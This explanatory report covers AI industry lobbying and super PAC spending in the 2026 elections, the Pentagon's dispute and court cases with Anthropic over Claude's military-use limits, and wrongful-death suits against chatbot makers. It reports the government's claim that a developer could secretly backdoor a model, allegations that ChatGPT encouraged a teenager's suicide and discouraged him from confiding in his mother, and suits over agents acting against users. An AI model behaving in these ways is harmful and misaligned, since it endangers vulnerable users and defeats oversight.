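The older technology companies spend much more on lobbying. Meta reported $7.1 million for the first quarter, when 11 large technology companies spent a combined $20 million, according to an analysis by the reform group Issue One in Fortune (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company. These totals cover lobbying on all issues, and Meta has many interests besides AI. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from clients of all kinds for work on AI alone in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

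Elections attract larger sums than lobbying does. Marc Andreessen's $25 million donation to one super PAC network was more than four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

### The two super PAC networks

That network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its biggest donors include Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which launched some months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, and Amodei personally gave $1 million.

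Each network runs one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Such a group builds up a huge fund, spends it against candidates who favor regulation, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. It doesn't need to win every race, because a legislator who sees a colleague lose after writing a bill may decide not to write one, even before the group spends anything on that legislator's own race.

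The network's public case against the RAISE Act was about competition with China. Lapowsky reports that its leaders had cited the Act as an example of state laws that would "slow American progress" and help China win. Brockman's money had gone to a campaign against the author of a law that his own company, OpenAI, later supported. By then Hochul had agreed to weaken the law, which may have made it easier to support.

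### The Bores race

Bores announced in October 2025 that he would run for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. Leading the Future released its first attack ad in December, months before the primary but only days before Hochul had to decide on the Act. It accused Bores of writing a bill that would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe". One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had scared Hochul, which is plausible but only one person's gut reaction.

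By the Democratic primary in June 2026, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to Stan, and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future got the result it paid for, but that result is hard to call a vote against regulating AI, because the winner also favored AI safety and the losing side had the larger budget. Bores told The Intercept afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

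### How much did they spend?

Published totals for the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $107 million. They mostly come from the same Federal Election Commission filings but measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $107 million | Money raised by AI-focused PACs, to mid-August | Tech Influence Watch |
| $55.5 million | Spending by those PACs on federal races, to mid-August | Tech Influence Watch |
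| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending in the primaries | Sledge |
| $8.5 million | The two networks' general election spending, to late October | The Intercept |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future's general election spending | Stan |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reported the August totals from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The $8.5 million figure is from The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

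The $79 million figure, also from White's tracker, is the best overall figure for congressional races. The two networks' primary and general election spending added up to about $59 million by late October. Some of the remaining $20 million is late spending, and much of the rest probably came from AI super PACs outside the two networks.

Sledge counted $21.3 million in spending on the Bores race from both networks combined, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. Neither explains the difference, which could come from rounding, late filings or different choices about which allied committees to include. By either count, this primary accounted for more than a quarter of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

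These totals may not properly capture some of the money. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that one watchdog says violates federal disclosure rules. If the watchdog is right, voters could see that the network had spent the money but could not clearly see what it had bought.

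### The November results

After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of Leading the Future's general election money went to candidates in safe seats.

Its largest expense in a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two of its super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan also reports, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, that most Republicans lost whether Leading the Future or Public First supported them.

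Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". That is generous, because most of the Republicans it backed also lost, in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The simplest explanation is that voters were turning against Republicans and neither network's money was enough to change their minds.

Win rates are a poor way to judge either network. White, in *Election results*, found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs achieved their goal in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent money in the primaries, or 91%. But only 72% of their money went to the winning side, because they lost some of their most expensive races. A super PAC can also raise its win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway.

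Voters gave their clearest verdict in local votes on data centers, rejecting the industry's position in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A town that restricts construction may stop a project and force the developer to build elsewhere, but this doesn't change how the developer has to test its models.

### What were people voting on?

Most of these results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI safety. Opponents of data centers cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Residents who voted against a data center for those reasons may have no opinion about whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

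These worries may still be connected. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centers and about AI systems "that no one asked for". He also mentioned automated jobs and the industry's own warnings that AI might kill everyone. Sledge called the past year's change in polls on AI and data centers startling, and noticed general election candidates competing to look more supportive of AI safety.

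Public support for regulation is much easier to find than an election decided by it. The 84% who backed the RAISE Act were answering a question about one bill, while voters choosing a member of Congress also have to consider party, prices and other issues. AI was unusually prominent in the 12th district race, but both leading candidates had campaigned on AI safety. An election like that can signal that the public cares about the issue, but it doesn't show what voters want the winner to require of developers.

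### Does the money deter legislators?

Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He seems right that it isn't persuading voters in the general election, but it may still influence lawmakers.

There is some evidence that super PAC opposition hasn't silenced legislators. In May 2026, while Leading the Future was campaigning against his co-author, Bores, Gounardes introduced a New York State Senate bill that would require the state to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by July 2028. This would fix one of the main weaknesses New York copied from California. A month after Bores lost, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress.

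But there is no record of bills that nobody dares to introduce, and a network with just over $20 million left can threaten legislators again in the next election. The network may also gain from supporting candidates in safe seats. Sledge suggests that the aim may be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", where a small number of members can be enough to stop a bill. Those members will owe the network something even though its money made little difference to their election.

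The rewriting of the RAISE Act is the best available evidence that industry pressure works, and it happened before voters went to the polls. The bill was popular and had already passed both chambers, but Governor Hochul removed the parts that could have stopped a model release. She may have agreed with the industry's arguments rather than feared its money, but either way, the people with the most direct interest in a weaker law got most of what they wanted.

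### Is Anthropic's money any different?

Supporters of Public First can say that it exists because its opponents spent first, and that safety advocates would lose without money. It is also unusual for an industry group in wanting rules that would bind its own backer.

Anthropic, however, is an AI company with a commercial interest in what those rules require. The Intercept treats both networks as industry money. Its managing editor, Maia Hibbett, said before the election that whichever party won, many winners would get to Congress "on the backs of Big Tech and special interests". That raises the possibility of regulatory capture, as Stigler described it. Anthropic has also tried to shape the laws it supports. According to San Francisco Public Press, it spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53 before endorsing it.

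The company gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections. The condition is meant to answer part of this objection, but it probably matters less than it seems to, because money for the nonprofit's other work can free up other people's donations for campaigns.

The laws offer only limited support for the charge of regulatory capture. New York's final revenue threshold exempts start-ups, whereas an established laboratory trying to keep out competitors would want the rules to cover them. The lower penalties, however, help Anthropic as much as OpenAI. Even if Public First is sincere about safety, voters still have a problem, because Anthropic is the main funder on the side of regulation and might stop paying if it decided that a particular rule went too far.

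## Federal support for AI labs and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government imposes few legal duties on frontier developers, but it buys their models, offers them land and faster permits, and promotes their projects. It can use its position as a customer, funder or promoter to ask them for things that no law requires. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions on military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration tried to cut the company off from all federal work and from every defense contractor. One federal court has ruled that this was illegal, while another has let the Pentagon exclude Claude under a different law.

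### What the government gives developers

The largest figure in this area is the $500 billion that private investors were supposed to spend over four years on Stargate, a plan to build data centers for OpenAI. Trump announced the plan at the White House in January 2025 with Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle. The government mostly contributed publicity and a promise to help with electricity.

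Trump's executive order of July 2025 on data centers sped up federal permits for large projects, opened federal land to them, and told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans and loan guarantees. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. The Energy Department signed memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These memoranda state an intention to cooperate but don't commit the government to paying anything.

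Developers also sell to the government directly. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. When it announced OpenAI's agreement, it had committed just under $2 million. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's later lawsuit.

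Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered theirs to federal agencies for $1, Google for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents. The companies were subsidizing the government, presumably so that officials would come to rely on their products before the price went up.

Federal loans and ownership stakes would tie the government and AI labs together more closely. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. Friar soon backed away from the remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. But the government had already taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel that August, in exchange for $8.9 billion in previously promised grants. A similar stake in a frontier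 developer might give the government some influence as a shareholder, but it would also give it a financial reason not to delay a profitable model.

### Dependence in both directions

A large customer can demand safety terms without waiting for Congress, and the Pentagon imposed some with Claude. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance only after 18 months of vetting, and it and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before putting it into use. In principle, the government could also refuse to buy from any developer that had not let outsiders audit its safety framework. The main limitation is that such terms usually cover only what the government buys. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, so testing those models provides little information about the ones Anthropic sells to everyone else.

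A government that needs a supplier may also hesitate to restrain it. In April 2026, while the administration was fighting Anthropic in court, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using the company's Mythos model. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos partly because it was concerned about the government's own share of Anthropic's computing power. But this need did not stop the Commerce Department from forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models in June.

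AI developers seem to depend less on the government's own spending than on its influence over other companies. The Pentagon would have paid Anthropic at most $200 million, or $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that losing its business with federal agencies and defense contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times that annual amount.

### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

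American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial ones, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited two uses:

- mass surveillance of Americans
- lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

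These prohibitions depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or switch off a model the Pentagon has deployed. The terms could still have had some effect, since officials may be reluctant to breach a contract, and an employee who objected to a use of Claude could have pointed to a clear rule. But a violation would probably have gone unnoticed outside the government.

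The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept these two. Amodei spent the next three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

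Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. This objection could presumably disappear as models improve. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency could use Claude to combine legally obtained records that it could never have afforded to pay people to read, and a more reliable model would make this problem worse.

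On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's position general policy by ordering the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses, and threatened it with two quite different penalties:

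1. He could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency.
2. He could invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential. Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to remove safety restrictions, whereas Biden had used it in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests.

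Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

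Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, terms that resembled those Anthropic had just lost its contract over. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes, and its limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so this limit was much weaker than a flat prohibition. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added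 a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI also emphasized technical protections, including a "safety layer" around its models. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. A safeguard that OpenAI runs itself could in some ways be stronger than Anthropic's contractual ban, which Anthropic had no way to enforce, but outsiders cannot tell how well the safety layer works on classified systems.

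xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work earlier that week, according to news reports at the time. Hegseth's remark about other vendors therefore had some basis. The Pentagon could buy a capable model from a company that asked for less, which made it easier to punish the one that asked for more.

### Two laws and two lawsuits

Anthropic sued twice on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that each statute was the basis for a separate designation.

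| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked | April 8: left in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

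The second case bypassed the trial court because the 2018 Act sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) notes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

In court, the government quickly retreated from Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said that defense contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the first designation, even a contractor writing software for a military system could use Claude as a tool. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic. But Hegseth never withdrew the order, and the government would not agree to an injunction against it.

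Anthropic had far more outside support than the government. The list of briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) includes 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only one brief supported the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic was also backed by the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that had asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. The group was fairly consistent in opposing government pressure on developers, although the RAISE Act pushed for more safety and the Pentagon for less.

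### Why the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial, on three main grounds.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing someone for speaking on public issues. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, in his memo justifying the designation, had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it had objected to Anthropic's contract terms. But those terms had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company high security clearances and officials praised its product.

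Due process normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before designating it a security risk and barring it from competing for contracts. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The delay mattered because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, which the company has no technical means of doing.

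Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin read this as applying to covert acts, so it does not cover a company that openly insists on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained to Congress which less drastic measures he had considered. The rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

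Lin also found that the security rationale was probably a pretext. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The email is perhaps the most damaging evidence in the case, since it is hard to see why an official would be close to signing a deal with a company he believed might sabotage American weapons.

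The government's fallback argument was slightly stronger. By the summer it was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude so that it followed the company's values against the Pentagon's wishes. Hidden behavior in AI models is a real technical concern, and tests can miss it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides whether to deploy it, but this may be too reassuring if the tests are not good enough. The government conceded, however, that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The argument would therefore apply equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic, which left the government with only the claim that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

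Anthropic did not win on everything. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. She also said the Pentagon can choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. It acknowledged that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk under the 2018 Act. But it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war.

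On September 25 a three-judge panel upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems presented a security risk covered by the Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found no constitutional violation. It attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

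The two rulings are legally compatible because they concern different statutes, but they give conflicting accounts of the same events. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. majority treated the designation as a reasonable response to a supplier's terms. Lin's account fits the public record better. The majority's would be easier to accept if Trump and Hegseth had quietly ended the contract.

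Critics also object to how the majority read the Act. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The technology trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

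On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that Anthropic has a reasonable chance.

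For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban on federal use and from Hegseth's order to defense contractors. The government's appeal against Lin's first injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, may eventually have to decide which account of the dispute to accept.

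### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth made a basically democratic argument, writing that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can defund a weapon, but neither can vote out Amodei. A company that could forbid particular military operations would have power that nobody had given it. Amodei seems to accept part of this argument, since he has listed AI companies among the actors that might misuse the technology to seize power.

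Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Thayer, who wrote the only brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

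Anthropic refused to supply Claude for two purposes, but it didn't claim a right to stop the Pentagon from doing anything, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can say a plane is unsafe above a certain weight without taking command of the air force. Democratic control of the military gives the government the final say over what its forces do, though it doesn't obviously oblige every company to sell the government every product on any terms.

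"All lawful uses" is also a less democratic standard than it sounds. Congress has not passed a law specifically on AI surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon writes much of its own policy on autonomous weapons, so the standard would leave many of these decisions to the officials who wanted the restrictions removed. Hegseth's appeal to the American people would be far more convincing if Congress had debated and authorized the two uses.

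The government's own conduct makes the safety case for its position rather weak. Hegseth objected to a supplier having the final say. He did not tell Amodei that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and he called Anthropic's worries understandable. Still, he demanded that Anthropic remove a safeguard, and the penalty for keeping it was meant to be severe enough to damage the whole company.

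### What did the rulings restrain?

Lin's ruling stopped federal agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and struck down Hegseth's order to defense contractors. The D.C. Circuit declined to restrain the government any further. Independent courts protected a developer that had criticized the government, which is valuable in a democracy, but they did not make the developer behave safely. Neither court imposed a duty on Anthropic or considered whether its models were safe for the public.

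Pressure from the Pentagon led Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions on military use during the negotiations, before anyone had threatened it with a designation. This pressure was arguably a constraint, but it pushed Anthropic toward less caution, and it affected the terms of use for one customer. There is no sign that the dispute changed how Anthropic trained or tested its models.

The administration punished Anthropic for restricting Claude too much, then less than four months later made the company withdraw Fable 5 because the model's safeguards were too easy to get around. In both cases, a few officials decided what they wanted from the company and, to get it, used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

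Other developers have probably learned from the dispute. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process, and 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would chill debate about catastrophic misuse. Lin's ruling should reassure them somewhat about speaking out. But under the D.C. Circuit's decision, refusing the Pentagon's terms can itself support a finding that a supplier is a security risk, so the safest course for a company that wants military customers is to accept "all lawful uses" from the start.

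## Lawsuits over deaths and copyright

Besides Anthropic's cases against the government, courts have received lawsuits from people who say AI developers harmed them. Since 2024, families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over suicides that they blame on chatbots, and authors have sued Anthropic for pirating their books. Chatbots have become more restrictive for teenagers since the first suits, and Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with the authors. Lawsuits are much less likely to prevent a catastrophe, because no company could pay the damages.

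### How liability can prevent harm

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would avoid $5 million in expected damages, even a selfish company should install it, whether or not a regulator has thought of it. Liability suits AI fairly well, because developers understand their models better than legislators do. But the incentive works only if victims can trace the harm to the developer, prove their case and collect the money.

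The families mainly claim negligence and strict product liability. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), it applies when a product is defective or unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use and injures someone. A plaintiff who wins gets compensatory damages for the injury. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a court can add punitive damages for malicious, reckless or fraudulent conduct, to punish the company and deter others.

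Lawsuits can also reveal what a developer did. During discovery, before trial, each side can demand the other's documents. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) points out that a company may have to hand over its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments even if it wins. That is more than California's SB 53 requires anyone to publish, although a settlement can keep most of it from the public.

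### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with bots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, started using it shortly after he turned 14 and became intensely attached to a bot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. The company is too small to count as a frontier developer, but Garcia also sued Google, which had by then rehired the startup's two founders.

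In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Character.AI had argued that its app was a service, and that product liability law did not cover intangible content and ideas. Conway held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check would be a design defect on this reading. Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Futurism reported, but Google and the founders remained in the case.

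Character.AI also claimed First Amendment protection. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts had repeatedly dismissed suits blaming media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and that users had their own right to receive what the chatbots said. Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory".

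Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms. The settlement gave the families some compensation without years of appeals, but it also prevented a higher court from reviewing Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like that ruling might give plaintiffs "false hope".

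### Two defenses that remain unsettled

The speech defense has some merit. If juries can punish a developer for what its chatbot says about suicide, the developer may make the chatbot refuse to discuss the subject, even with people who would benefit from talking about it. A higher court could still decide that a model's output is protected speech. Plaintiffs would then probably have to base their claims on design choices, such as missing age checks or a bot that claims to be human.

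The other defense is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people can't usually sue Facebook over a user's post. A chatbot writes its own sentences, which suggests that its developer should not get this protection. The law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. A developer can reply that the model only recombines its users' prompts and other people's writing in its training data. Character.AI did not use this defense when it asked Conway to dismiss the case, so *Garcia* did not test it.

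### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help with a suicide note. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended the conversations. They also allege that OpenAI compressed safety testing of the model, GPT-4o, into a week so that it could launch the model before a Google event.

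*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the parents' main product claim, that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. If a jury accepted the allegation about testing, it would be punishing a company for when it chose to release a model, which no American statute on AI has yet done.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It said that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It blamed his "misuse" of the product, citing terms that barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. It also invoked Section 230.

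OpenAI's argument about misuse is rather weak. Product liability covers foreseeable uses, and a company whose software flags hundreds of messages about self-harm can hardly call such a use unforeseeable. Its argument about causation is stronger, because suicide usually has several causes and it is hard to know what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

The case is moving slowly. In February 2026 a California court grouped it with eleven others (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs' motion covered eight of the twelve, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply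 as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, a year after the Raines sued, the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), and OpenAI had released several generations of models in the meantime.

### Rulings and new suits in 2026

Courts can act faster when someone is in immediate danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had reinforced his delusions about her. Within days, a California judge ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was binding but covered only one account, which OpenAI had already suspended.

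The same month, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling addressed whether the case overlapped too much with others in state court, not whether OpenAI is liable.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming its products were safe, especially for children. The suits also mention agents that act against their users' intentions, and Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These claims about agents are much closer to AI safety researchers' concerns than the family suits are.

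### What the companies changed

Both companies added protections after the families sued.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Pop-ups directing users who mention self-harm to a helpline |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate model for users under 18 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts if a teenager seems to be in acute distress |
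| October 2025 | OpenAI | A model update to improve responses to people in crisis |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates users' ages and applies teen protections |

The timing suggests that the suits influenced the companies. Character.AI announced its pop-ups the same week that Garcia sued. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post admitting that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A week later, it promised parental controls within the month.

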